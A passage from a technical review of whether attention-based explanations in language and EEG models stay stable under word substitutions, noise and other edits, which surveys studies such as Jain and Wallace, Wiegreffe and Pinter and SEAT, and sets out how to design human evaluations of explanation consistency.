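The choice of synonym evidently matters more than the choice of word, partly because the search selects the largest of many changes. News items in one of the datasets average 45 words. Replacing 20% of the words in an item of that length means replacing nine, and with up to 15 candidates for each, the program may try 135 versions or more. The largest of 135 changes can look alarming even when a typical one is small. A worst-case score is useful to someone worried about deliberate manipulation, while random edits are a better guide to the effect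 of a user happening to write "labourers" instead of "workers".

When the researchers applied disruptive edits found for one model or explanation method to another, the correlation fell further than with random edits, in some cases by about 0.4 more when a tenth of the words were replaced. They also compiled fixed lists of the most frequent replacements from half of the test texts and applied them to the other half without further search. These replacements also lowered the correlation more than random edits did.

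The lists also show that the program's "synonyms" can differ in meaning from the words they replace. It most often replaced "movie" with "cinematographic", "oil" with "tar", and "reuters" with "goldman". In one news item shown in the paper, it replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". Neither of the program's conditions rules out this change, because both names have the same part of speech and the item still counts as world news. The researchers report that the similarity of the sentence embeddings stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but reversed instructions can score far higher. The worst-case results therefore include both unstable explanations and explanations that changed because the content did.

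### Which attention was most stable

Ivankay and colleagues found that transformer attention seemed more robust than the other explanations they tested, but BERT's marker tokens may have contributed to this result. In the earlier music example, the correlation between the two lists was 0.74. If a marker is added to both lists with 80% of the weight, and the six words share the remaining 20% in the same proportions as before, the correlation rises to 0.999, even though the words' relative weights still differ as much between the lists. If the reported correlations included the markers, they would make transformer attention look more stable than it would in a display of the words alone.

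Averaging over heads could have a similar effect. If one head moves 10% of its weight from "columbus" to "fly" and another does the opposite, their average stays the same. To avoid this, Ivankay and colleagues ran the search separately on each of BERT's 144 heads, replacing at most 20% of the words. Heads in later layers were generally less robust than heads in earlier ones, and heads within a layer were about equally robust.

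Why attention displays from early layers are steadier remains a question for future work. One plausible reason is that the effects of an edit accumulate, since each layer mixes changed vectors into more of the others. A display from an early layer may then be steadier only because it reflects less of the context, which would be a poor reason to prefer it.

Depth can't be the whole explanation, however. The slot-type tables built by Gunaratna and colleagues use the output of BERT's last layer, and judges still rated them almost perfectly consistent. This could be because the tables had direct supervision, because the edits were not chosen to disrupt them, or because the three-point scale would have missed small shifts. A worst-case search on the tables would show whether supervision makes them hard to disturb or the original edits were just easy.

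### A search with more fluent replacements

The group's second program, TransformerExplanationAttack, is the search already described for estimating k. The main difference from the first is that it hides a word and has a language model suggest replacements that fit the sentence. The first program ignored the surrounding words, so it turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key" instead of "hit the delete key".

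Querying a language model separately for every word is slow, so Ivankay and colleagues used the smaller DistilBERT and hid several words at once. For a 100-word text with a limit of 15 replacements, hiding five words at a time takes three queries instead of 15. These two changes made the program about as fast as its predecessor, while using full-size BERT and hiding one word at a time took about twice as long.

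They tested 16 combinations of model and explanation method on each dataset. Four of these paired attention with the same four models as before. They recorded k as the share of replaced words increased and calculated the area under the resulting curve. For most combinations, the area was larger than with the first program, by 30% to 50% when sentence embeddings measured the change in the text and by 50% to 150% when perplexity did.

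The 30% to 150% gains in k don't measure how much further the explanations moved, because k also rises when the edited text is closer to the original. For one news item about wireless chips, the two programs disturbed the explanation almost equally, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28, but k was 20 for the second program and 4 for the first. Nearly all of that difference came from how close the edited texts were to the original. Across the experiments, the second program produced lower correlations and more fluent text than the first, so it is the stronger search, though not by 30% to 150%.

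An edit can change a text's meaning and still leave it fluent. In one sports item, the program changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers". The item is about Ben Roethlisberger, the quarterback of the Pittsburgh Steelers, who were about to face a rival on a winning streak. The edit sets him against his own team, yet the two versions had a sentence similarity of 0.97. In the item about wireless chips, the model's confidence in its prediction also rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so the model was not treating the two versions alike. These results don't settle whether a changed explanation is at fault in such cases.

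The comparison was only with the first program, not with random edits, so it shows that the search improved but not how far its edits go beyond ordinary variation in wording.

Both programs replace words one for one. The first explicitly forbids insertions and deletions because they change the length of the input. One-for-one replacement avoids the problem of matching words between versions, but neither program tests a full rephrasing such as "i need a flight to indianapolis from columbus on monday morning". Their results therefore don't show how much a rephrasing would change attention. A typical rephrasing might disturb attention less than the worst set of synonyms, but a change of word order might disturb it in ways that no substitution can.

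### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers less direct evidence about current language models. It covers how attention is distributed and how to trace an answer back to the prompt, but doesn't compare attention before and after a rewording.

The first difficulty is the attention sink, the large share of weight that often goes to the opening tokens. It can hide a shift among the other words, just as BERT's marker tokens can. Suppose a sink has 95% of the weight, and three words share the rest in the proportions 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Raising the second word's score by 0.7 gives a distance of 0.015 if the tester keeps the sink, and 0.16 if the tester drops it and renormalises the remaining weights. In Emadi's training runs, one token came to dominate a minority of rows, which made those rows much less sensitive. An average over all rows would combine them with rows that remained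 sensitive.

The second difficulty is that a generative model's output depends partly on what it has already generated. A classifier produces one label from the input, but a language model may write several sentences of reasoning before its answer, and the prompt may affect the answer mainly through those sentences. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that the usual methods miss this indirect influence because they count only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token.

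Their method, CAGE, starts from any set of scores for how much each earlier token influenced each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and makes each row sum to 1, so attention weights would fit without adjustment. With these rows in a matrix A, the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct influences, A² the influences that pass through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum ends because each token can depend only on earlier ones.

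For example, suppose a prompt mentions Columbus and Indianapolis, and the model writes a one-token intermediate step before a one-token answer. The answer has an attention weight of 0.1 on each city and 0.8 on the step, and the step has 0.9 on Columbus and 0.1 on Indianapolis. The direct weights make the cities look equally important. With the indirect route through the step included, Columbus has 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and Indianapolis has 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

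Suppose a rewording makes the step divide its weight equally between the cities but leaves the answer's own weights the same. The direct explanation of the answer doesn't change, but the traced one goes from 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.50 and 0.50. A robustness test that used only the answer's row would miss this change.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It improved on direct scores by an average of up to 40% in tests of faithfulness and of how well the explanations matched passages known to be relevant. They did not test whether the explanations stay stable under edits. They describe the method as an abstraction rather than a direct reading of the model's computation. It adds up influences as if the model were linear, but the model is nonlinear.

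Tracing also makes robustness harder to test, because a reworded prompt may lead the model to write different intermediate sentences, so the two sets of weights no longer cover the same tokens. A tester can restore the match by making the model read the original answer after both prompts, but the second explanation is then for text the model might not have written.

### Attention maps under noise

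A more direct test used recordings of brain activity instead of language. In *Beyond Accuracy: Robustness, Interpretability and Expressiveness of EEG Foundation Models*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) compared six models pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They examined attention only in the two most accurate models, REVE and NeuroRVQ.

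The researchers trained the models on clean recordings and added noise only at test time. For each layer, they added up the attention each electrode received and averaged it over heads, time, recordings and repeated training runs. They then mapped the averages onto the scalp for four tasks, such as recognising a movement or telling whether a person's eyes were open.

REVE's maps shifted further as more noise was added, and became nearly uniform when the noise had about three times the power of the signal. NeuroRVQ's maps were more stable, and around the sixth layer they still closely resembled the clean maps when the noise was as strong as the signal. Both models' maps stayed close to the originals when weaker noise was added only to the brain region most relevant to the task.

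At the strongest of these noise levels, REVE lost 39.6 percentage points of accuracy on the movement task and NeuroRVQ lost 43.0. Over the four tasks, the average losses were almost the same, at 25.4 points for REVE and 25.0 for NeuroRVQ. NeuroRVQ's attention kept more of its pattern even though the model's accuracy fell about as much as REVE's, so someone who saw only the maps could easily have concluded that NeuroRVQ was less affected by the noise.

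Noise that strong destroys information and changes many predictions, so this isn't strictly a test of robustness, and a steady map could even be a fault. The comparison also relies on how averaged maps look rather than on a distance measure, and averaging may have cancelled out shifts in individual recordings. With only two models, it can't show which feature of NeuroRVQ's design or training kept its attention steady. But it does show that the attention of two similarly accurate models can respond very differently to the same disturbance, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

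## What a changed or unchanged explanation shows about the model

The distance between two sets of attention weights shows how far attention moved, but not whether it should have moved. That depends on how the prediction changed and whether the model reached both predictions in the same way.

Suppose a tester changes "fly" to "travel" in "monday morning i would like to fly from columbus to indianapolis". The meaning is the same, so the label of "indianapolis" should stay the same, and so should its row in the arrival-city table. Four outcomes are possible:

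| | Prediction unchanged | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention barely changed** | The explanation is robust to this edit. It may be faithful, or the output may hardly depend on it. | The attention weights don't account for the change, which came from another part of the computation. |
| **Attention changed** | The explanation isn't robust. Either it is unreliable, or the model reached the same answer in a different way. | The model itself was unstable, and a faithful explanation might well have changed too. |

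The cases in the right-hand column fall outside the definition of robustness but are still worth counting. The output can change while the attention weights stay the same, because the values being averaged have changed. A reader who saw only the two displays would then have no sign that the output had changed.

A contrast edit should change the prediction, but whether it should also move the attention weight depends on the edit. If "great" becomes "awful" in a film review, the weight can reasonably stay on the adjective, since that word determines the sentiment in both versions. Swapping "from" and "to" in the Columbus request should move the weight. An outcome counts as a failure if it differs from what the tester wrote down as the expected result for that edit.

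### When the model's reasoning changes

Most robustness tests treat changed attention with an unchanged prediction as a fault in the explanation. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model's reasoning may have changed, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Small edits can change a model's answer, so two inputs that look alike to people can lead to very different computations. Discarding the edits that change the prediction is a weak safeguard, because different computations can produce the same prediction. For example, a two-class model that reasoned at random would still repeat its answer half the time.

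To demonstrate this, Ju and colleagues needed a model whose reasoning they could observe without using an explanation method, so they trained one with two parts. An extractor selects some of the words in a sentence, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. If the selection changes, the classifier must be using different information. The extractor selected 20% of the words on SST-2, a set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and 40% on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's accuracy was 85.6% on SST-2 and about 66% on MNLI.

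They then adapted TextFooler, a program that swaps in synonyms to change a model's prediction. Their version kept the prediction fixed and searched for synonyms that minimized the overlap between the new selection and the old one. They measured overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with no word in common, and counted a word and its synonym as the same.

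| Share of words replaced | SST-2 | MNLI (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.43 and 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.37 and 0.43 |

With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences had an edited version whose selection shared no words with the original selection. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

These scores are close to chance. Two random selections of 20% of a sentence's words have an average F1 of about 0.20, and two selections of 40% have about 0.40. The search could therefore make the new selection almost unrelated to the old one. However, "no overlap" is not unusual when each selection has only about four words. In a 19-word sentence, two random choices of four words have nothing in common 35% of the time.

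The experiment shows that similar meaning and an identical label don't guarantee similar reasoning, but not how often the reasoning changes in an ordinary test, because Ju and colleagues looked for the worst edits and did not compare them with random ones. In the searches by Ivankay and colleagues, random synonyms disturbed explanations much less than chosen ones. Some of the edits may also have changed the meaning, since human raters in the study by Morris and colleagues often didn't accept that TextFooler's edits preserved it.

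The extractor may also be unusually fragile. It either passes a word on or drops it, so a tiny change in a word's score can remove the word, whereas an attention weight would change only slightly. Because the extractor is part of this model, removing a word is a real change in the model's reasoning. A classifier that reads every word at once has no such cut-off and could be more stable.

What counts as different reasoning is also debatable. Suppose the extractor passes on "warm" from "a warm, funny film", but passes on "funny" after an edit elsewhere in the sentence. The selections don't overlap, but both are words of praise. The extractor also processes the whole sentence, so it could determine the label itself and pass on any word that leads the classifier to predict that label. Ju and colleagues write that without overlap we cannot suppose the reasoning was similar, which seems too strong.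 They also note that similar selections are necessary but not sufficient for similar reasoning, so the reasoning may sometimes have changed even when the selected words did not.

One remedy they suggest is to test explanations on models that are harder to disturb, for example after adversarial training, which exposes a model to worst-case disturbances while it learns. The other is to calibrate the model's confidence scores so that they are reliable, then exclude low-confidence predictions, since a model's reasoning is more random when it is unsure.

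Both should help, but a confident model can still reach its answer in several ways. Another experiment by Ju and colleagues shows that confidence is only loosely related to sensible reasoning. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Attention that looks stable in a tougher model may also not be stable in the model people use, because they are different models.

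A tester can't excuse every unstable explanation by saying that the model's reasoning changed, because then no edit would ever count against an explanation. Someone who thinks the reasoning changed needs evidence other than the attention weights, such as how removing particular words affects the model's output before and after the edit.

### Whether the output depends on the attention

If attention weights stay the same after an edit, the model may still be using the same words, or the weights may have little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace addressed the second possibility in 2019 by keeping the input fixed and testing how the weights relate to the prediction.

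"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Agreement between the rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent networks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets and classes, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

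Next they shuffled each input's attention weights 100 times, leaving everything else in the model fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small even when one word originally had a large weight. In the film review where "waste" stands out, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Finally, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many inputs, they found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was near the maximum of 0.69. The film review still scored 0.01 when the weight moved from "waste" to "was".

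One exception was a simpler model that processes each word separately, where attention agreed with gradients much better (0.48 to 0.84). Another was hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetic, where changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words clearly indicate the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also accept that gradients and word deletions are not a ground truth for word importance, and that a large number of unimportant words may lower the rank correlation.

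Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlations convincing but not the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each input, bypassing the part of the model that normally computes them, and nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. A 179-word review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is unsurprising that a search finds alternatives.

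So Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train one. Their adversary learns to imitate an existing model's predictions while moving its attention away from that model's, by minimising

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ is a prediction and α is a set of attention weights, with a marking the adversary and b the original model. TVD (total variation distance) and KL both measure how much two distributions differ, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. On IMDb film reviews, one adversary's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average, while its attention had an average divergence of 0.615. A model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with different attention, although matching the predictions was harder than when the weights were chosen separately for each input.

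They then tested whether the adversary's attention was as informative as the original's. They gave each set of weights to a simple network that sees one word at a time and trained the network to make the same classifications. The table gives its F1 scores, which here measure accuracy:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
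| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia notes, the original attention weights were much more useful to a second network than the adversary's, so training had put information about the task into the original weights. This is good evidence that ordinary attention isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because weights that help a second network may not be what the first network relied on.

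A robustness test may not distinguish the adversary from the original model. The two models make almost the same predictions with very different attention, but the attention of each could stay steady when "film" is changed to "movie". Judges could then give both sets of displays full marks for consistency.

*Staying True to Your Word* offers a reason why attention weights sometimes have little effect on the final score. In these classifiers, that score is a weighted average of scores computed from each word's internal vector. If three words have scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, any set of attention weights gives a result between 2.9 and 3.1. If the scores are 6, 0 and 0, weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 give 3.0, but swapping the first and last weights gives 1.2. Ordinary recurrent classifiers tend to give words similar scores, because each word's vector picks up information from the whole sentence.

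The paper reports that a model depends more on its attention weights when a training penalty keeps each word's vector close to the word itself. On IMDb, replacing the trained weights with equal ones lowered an ordinary model's F1 score by 10.0 points, from 88.3. With the penalty, the score fell by 56.2 points, from 87.1. The paper argues that this sensitivity supports using attention as an explanation, because fewer alternative sets of weights would have given the same answer. In a preliminary test without the penalty, a three-layer network lost only 1.2 points, which suggests that deeper models may not depend more on one attention layer.

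Other tests removed items from the average instead of rearranging the weights. Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the rest of the model again. Their reported results are mainly for models whose last attention layer weights the sentences of a document, typically ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the most weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. The model may still have used the top sentence in these documents, since several sentences may each be enough for the classification.

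Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the prediction changed. Removing them in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than an order based on gradients. In ten of the 16 models whose word vectors include context, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the test documents. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which fits the evidence better than the claim in either paper's title in the 2019 dispute.

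A large attention weight can even fall on an item that counts against the prediction, because attention weights are never negative and so can't distinguish support from opposition. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, replace the item with the largest weight and check whether the model's confidence falls, as it should if the item supported the answer. In one case, a model answered "donut" when asked what a girl in a picture was eating. Removing the 10% of image regions with the most attention raised its confidence by 0.12. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine explanation methods they tested, and methods that combined it with gradients did much better. An attention-based explanation could therefore highlight the same misleading word after every edit and still count as perfectly robust.

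*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) reports more favourable evidence. Wen and colleagues estimated how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry about the output. In recurrent networks that compute attention scores with a small neural network, vectors with more weight consistently tended to carry more information. This relationship did not hold when the weights were nearly equal, so a swap in rank between two close weights should count for little in a robustness test. The relationship also held for attention trained to differ from the original. Wen and colleagues find this encouraging, but it could equally mean that their test, like a robustness test, can't be used to choose between two very different explanations.

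Recent work on language models suggests something similar. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the average attention on those words by 16% in one model and 24% in another. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They seemed to get slightly worse in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but this was based on only two runs. The researchers did not check whether attention also increased at the longer distances where they measured the predictions. Because the result concerns grammatical words, it also doesn't show that attention to "columbus" would be equally unimportant.

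*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when an open model can stand in for a closed one, compares models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The median agreement between models on the effect of deleting text is 0.451 for whole sentences and 0.168 for single words, while the agreement between their attention hardly changes. Similar attention in two models is therefore poor evidence that the same words affect their answers, though the effect of deleting one word is usually small and hard to measure.

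Attention may still contain useful evidence even when it isn't used directly as the explanation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) averages the attention from a stretch of generated text to an image region, separately for every head in every layer. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 averages, which a trained estimator uses to predict what would happen if the region were removed. Researchers can check these predictions by actually removing the region. A robustness test for this kind of explanation should compare the estimator's predictions rather than the raw attention weights.

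### Training attention to be stable

If unstable attention is the problem, one response is to train it to be stable. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing ordinary attention with Stable and Explainable Attention. Its opening example changes "This film is just plain horrible" to "This movie is just plain terrible". All four versions of the model it compares gave the original sentence a 99.9% probability of being negative.

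| Training | Divergence between the two sets of attention weights | Prediction after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.012 | 59.2% positive |
| Adversarial, disturbing the word vectors | 0.014 | 99.9% negative |
| Adversarial, disturbing the attention | 0.004 | 56.8% positive |
| SEAT | 0.00000008 | 98.9% negative |

In this example, which Hu and colleagues offer as a case of unstable attention, the ordinary model's attention diverged by less than 2% of the maximum, but its prediction changed dramatically. A stability score for the attention would have missed the problem. Among the first three models, the one whose attention moved most kept its prediction, while the one whose attention moved least reversed it.

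The two adversarial methods, which are older, add a small disturbance to either the word vectors or the attention during training. They choose the disturbance that most increases the model's error, so that the model learns to handle it. Hu and colleagues object that neither method keeps the new attention close to the original, so it may no longer explain what the original attention explained.

SEAT therefore has three conditions. Write w for the ordinary attention weights on input x, w̃ for the new ones, and y(x, w) for the prediction made with weights w:

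1. The predictions stay close: D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) ≤ γ.
2. The top words stay similar: Vₖ(w̃, w) ≥ β, where Vₖ is the top-k overlap.
3. The prediction barely moves when something disturbs the new weights: D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ≤ α for every disturbance δ of size R or less.

D₁ and D₂ measure the difference between predictions, and α, β, γ and R are limits that the researcher chooses. Top-k overlap changes in jumps, which gradient-based training can't use, so Hu and colleagues replace it with a smoother quantity, Lₖ. This is the average absolute difference between the two sets of weights, taken over the top k words of each. Training then minimises the average over the inputs of

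D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) + λ₂Lₖ(w, w̃) + λ₁ max D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ))

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term. Each round has two stages. The algorithm first holds w̃ fixed and adjusts δ in small steps to do as much damage to the prediction as it can, shrinking δ whenever it exceeds the size limit. It then holds δ fixed and adjusts w̃ to reduce the whole sum.

Hu and colleagues tested SEAT with two kinds of recurrent network and with BERT. The figures below are for BERT after they replaced one random word in each text with its closest synonym.

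| Dataset | Divergence, ordinary | Divergence, SEAT | F1, ordinary | F1, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.628 | 0.000000002 | 0.721 | 0.716 |
| SST | 0.315 | 0.000002 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| Hate speech | 0.491 | 0.000009 | 0.493 | 0.555 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.585 | 0.000011 | 0.845 | 0.847 |

The predictions also became more stable, and accuracy barely fell. The distances between predictions are well above 1 in places, so they aren't on the usual scale and are only useful for comparing methods. SEAT was also best or tied for best in every comparison on three other measures. One of these tests whether the prediction changes when the top words are removed, and another tests whether it stays the same when only those words are kept. The results on these two tests are some evidence of faithfulness, which is more than most robustness studies provide.

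The divergences are so low that SEAT's weights may be nearly equal. Total variation distance can't exceed the square root of twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so even on Rotten Tomatoes less than 0.5% of the weight moved on average. Ordinary attention moved a great deal on the same texts, and SEAT's second condition asks for top words similar to the ordinary ones. If the ordinary top words change after an edit, SEAT's should often change too. The simplest explanation for how they could do so with so little movement is that the weights are nearly equal, so a tiny shift can reorder them. The ranking might then be informative even though the shading looked almost uniform. Measuring the entropy of the weights would show whether they are nearly equal.

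The ordinary figures are also odd. A divergence of 0.628 is 91% of the maximum, which would mean that replacing one word with a synonym moved almost all the attention weight to other words. Misalignment could explain part of this divergence if some synonyms split into a different number of tokens than the original words and the comparison went position by position.

SEAT's third condition is the most contentious. It requires the prediction to stay the same when the attention weights are disturbed, which Jain and Wallace treat as evidence against attention as an explanation. Hu and colleagues write that ideally R would be infinite and α zero. Every possible set of weights would then give the same prediction, so the weights would explain nothing, and a model that ignored its attention completely would meet this ideal.

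The conflict is less stark in practice because R is finite. Jain and Wallace searched for the most different weights they could find, whereas SEAT guards against small disturbances. A model's prediction could reasonably stay the same when 1% of the weight moves and change when the weight moves from "horrible" to "just". A tester could check this by disturbing the weights more and more and plotting how far the prediction moves. A curve that starts flat and then rises would fit both views, while one that stays flat would support Jain and Wallace.

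The second condition treats ordinary attention as the standard to preserve, so if the top words under ordinary attention were not the reason for the prediction, SEAT's top words may not be either. The main experiments include no contrast edits, so they don't show whether SEAT's attention changes when it should.

### Tests to run alongside a robustness test

Contrast edits are the easiest addition because they use the same measurements. If swapping "from" and "to" shifts the arrival-city row no more than changing "fly" to "travel" did, the row's stability is no evidence that it reflects how the model finds the destination. If the row shifts much more, and in the direction the tester predicted beforehand, the attention at least responds to the relevant difference. The output still might not depend on the attention, which might change with the meaning of the request while the model finds the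 destination in another way.

Shuffling a trained model's attention weights is a more direct test of whether its output depends on them than retraining the model with frozen attention weights. Retraining this way lowered the score of Gunaratna and colleagues' slot-filling model by less than half a point. The tester should shuffle only the weights that the display shows, because shuffling every head in a large transformer at once would almost always ruin the output and reveal little about the one head or average on display. For slot filling, it also makes sense to record the score of the label being explained, as the overall score may hide a large effect on one slot type.

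Removing highly weighted words most directly tests what readers assume the display means. The tester removes the top words, separately removes the same number of randomly chosen words as a control, and compares how each removal changes the model's confidence in its original answer. Several words may each be enough to support the answer, so it is better to remove one, then two, then three than to rely on a single deletion. Confidence should fall, and a rise would mean that the highlighted word had been lowering it.

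The result depends on how the test removes words. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods for the same BERT classifier, and each method scored best when the test removed words the same way the method did. One method deleted words, one replaced them with words to which BERT assigned a high probability, and one replaced them with padding tokens. Each test therefore partly measured how closely a method resembled the test. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over three kinds of removal: deleting the word, replacing it with a mask marker, and setting its attention weight to zero.

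When a word is removed, a model may also react to the gap instead of to the missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that removing words is a valid test only if the model was trained on inputs with words missing. They work for Guide Labs, the company that developed Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it by masking random words throughout, so a masked word is a familiar input. Most language models have had no such training. BERT was pretrained with mask markers, but a slot-filling model built on it may not have been trained with any since. Training the slot-filling model further on requests with some words masked would make removal tests more trustworthy, but the model tested would then be slightly different.

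Removing words both before and after the edit can also help address the objection that the model's reasoning changed. Suppose that changing "fly" to "travel" moves the top weight in the row for "indianapolis" from "columbus" to "travel". If masking "columbus" lowers the model's confidence in the arrival-city label by 0.30 in both versions, and masking the verb has almost no effect in either, the model seems to have kept using the origin, and the shift in attention is probably misleading. If "columbus" matters only before the edit and "travel" only after it, the model's reasoning probably did change, and the shift in attention reflects that. If neither word matters in either version, the attention moved between two words that didn't affect the label, and the display would have been misleading even if it hadn't changed.

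## Designing a human evaluation of consistency

A calculation can show that an edit moved 14% of the attention weight, but it takes human judges to show whether a reader would notice. Judges can also compare the displays for two differently worded requests without a program first matching every word. Their ratings depend on the question they are asked, the pairs they see and how the weights are displayed, so a tester should settle all three before collecting ratings.

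### What to ask the judges

A tester can ask a judge whether two displays look alike, whether they give the same reason for a label, or what label the judge expects from the model. The answers may not agree. Suppose an edit swaps the two cities in "from columbus to indianapolis" and the shading stays in place. The displays look alike, but they give the same reason only if the judge takes that reason to be "the city before the destination" rather than "columbus".

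The best main question is probably how alike the displays look, because it leaves the least to interpretation. The instructions still have to tell the judges to match slot values by role, so that "boston" and "new york" count as the same word if both are the destination.

Human evaluations have no standard answer format. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated generated text. Yes-or-no judgments appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales (rating scales with labelled points) in 22% each, and numeric scales in 21%.

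A rating scale records degrees of similarity, but people use scales differently. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students rate explanations from 1 to 7, and the ratings of a single method had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.1 points. Labels that describe something visible should help. The middle point of the three-point scale that Gunaratna and colleagues used covered almost everything between identical and unrelated displays. A four-point scale could divide that range:

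| Rating | Label |
|---|---|
| 4 | The same word or words stand out most, and the rest looks much the same |
| 3 | The same word or words stand out most, but the rest looks different |
| 2 | Different words stand out most, but the displays share some highlighted words |
| 1 | The displays share no highlighted words |

A rating of 2 or below is a natural definition of failure, because it means a reader would name a different word as the main reason for the prediction. A separate option, "nothing stands out", would catch nearly uniform attention, which judges might otherwise rate as perfectly consistent.

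In a forced-choice task, the judge sees the original display and two others, one from the edited request and one from an unrelated request with the same slot types, and picks the one closer to the original. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Judges don't need to agree on what a 3 means, as they would with a rating scale, but the result is only relative. They could choose correctly every time even if the edit changed the attention a lot, as long as the unrelated display differed more. A score near 50% is ambiguous. The edit may have changed the attention as much as a different request would, or all three displays may look the same because the model uses one template for the slot type. Judges should therefore be able to answer "no difference". *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, recommends that the statistical analysis of human comparisons account for such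 ties.

Prediction tasks test whether people learn anything about the model from a display. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, none of them based on attention, on film reviews and on records used to predict income. In one task, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. They made these predictions first without explanations and then again, on the same inputs, with an explanation of the original prediction. Average accuracy before the explanations was 63%. Only one method clearly improved it, by 9.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 18 points. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations alone. Seeing the inputs a second time might also help a little, so a group that repeats the task without explanations would be a useful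 control.

The participants' ratings were a poor guide to these gains. Participants rated whether each explanation showed why the system thought what it did. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range includes zero, though Hase and Bansal note that they haven't ruled out a relationship. They collected ratings of quality, not similarity, but people who can't tell which explanations help them are unlikely to get better at it by noticing which ones stay the same.

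There is less evidence on attention in prediction tasks. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) mentions a study in which people predicted a model's output from the explanation alone, and attention-based explanations were useful. But in such a task, the explanation itself can reveal the answer. If a display highlights only "awful", people can guess that the model called the review negative, whether or not the model used that word.

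In a slot-filling version, judges would see the original request with the model's labels and an attention display, then predict how the model labels "indianapolis" in an edited request. The model is usually right, so judges could score well by ignoring the display and always giving the correct label. If the model labels 95% of the words correctly, they would score 95%. Hase and Bansal avoided this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions and choosing edits so that half changed the model's output. To test consistency as well, a tester could give some judges the display for the original request and others the display for a paraphrase of it. If the explanation is consistent, both groups should predict equally well. This takes far more work than a rating, so it makes sense as a second study on a smaller set of requests.

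### Judges, training and blinding

The judges should resemble the people who will read the displays, such as developers for a debugging tool or ordinary users for a consumer product. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' review that described their evaluators, 50% recruited domain experts, 31% recruited students and 13% used the papers' own authors. Authors know what they hope to find, so they shouldn't judge. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, that a uniform group of experts may agree partly because its members share the same biases.

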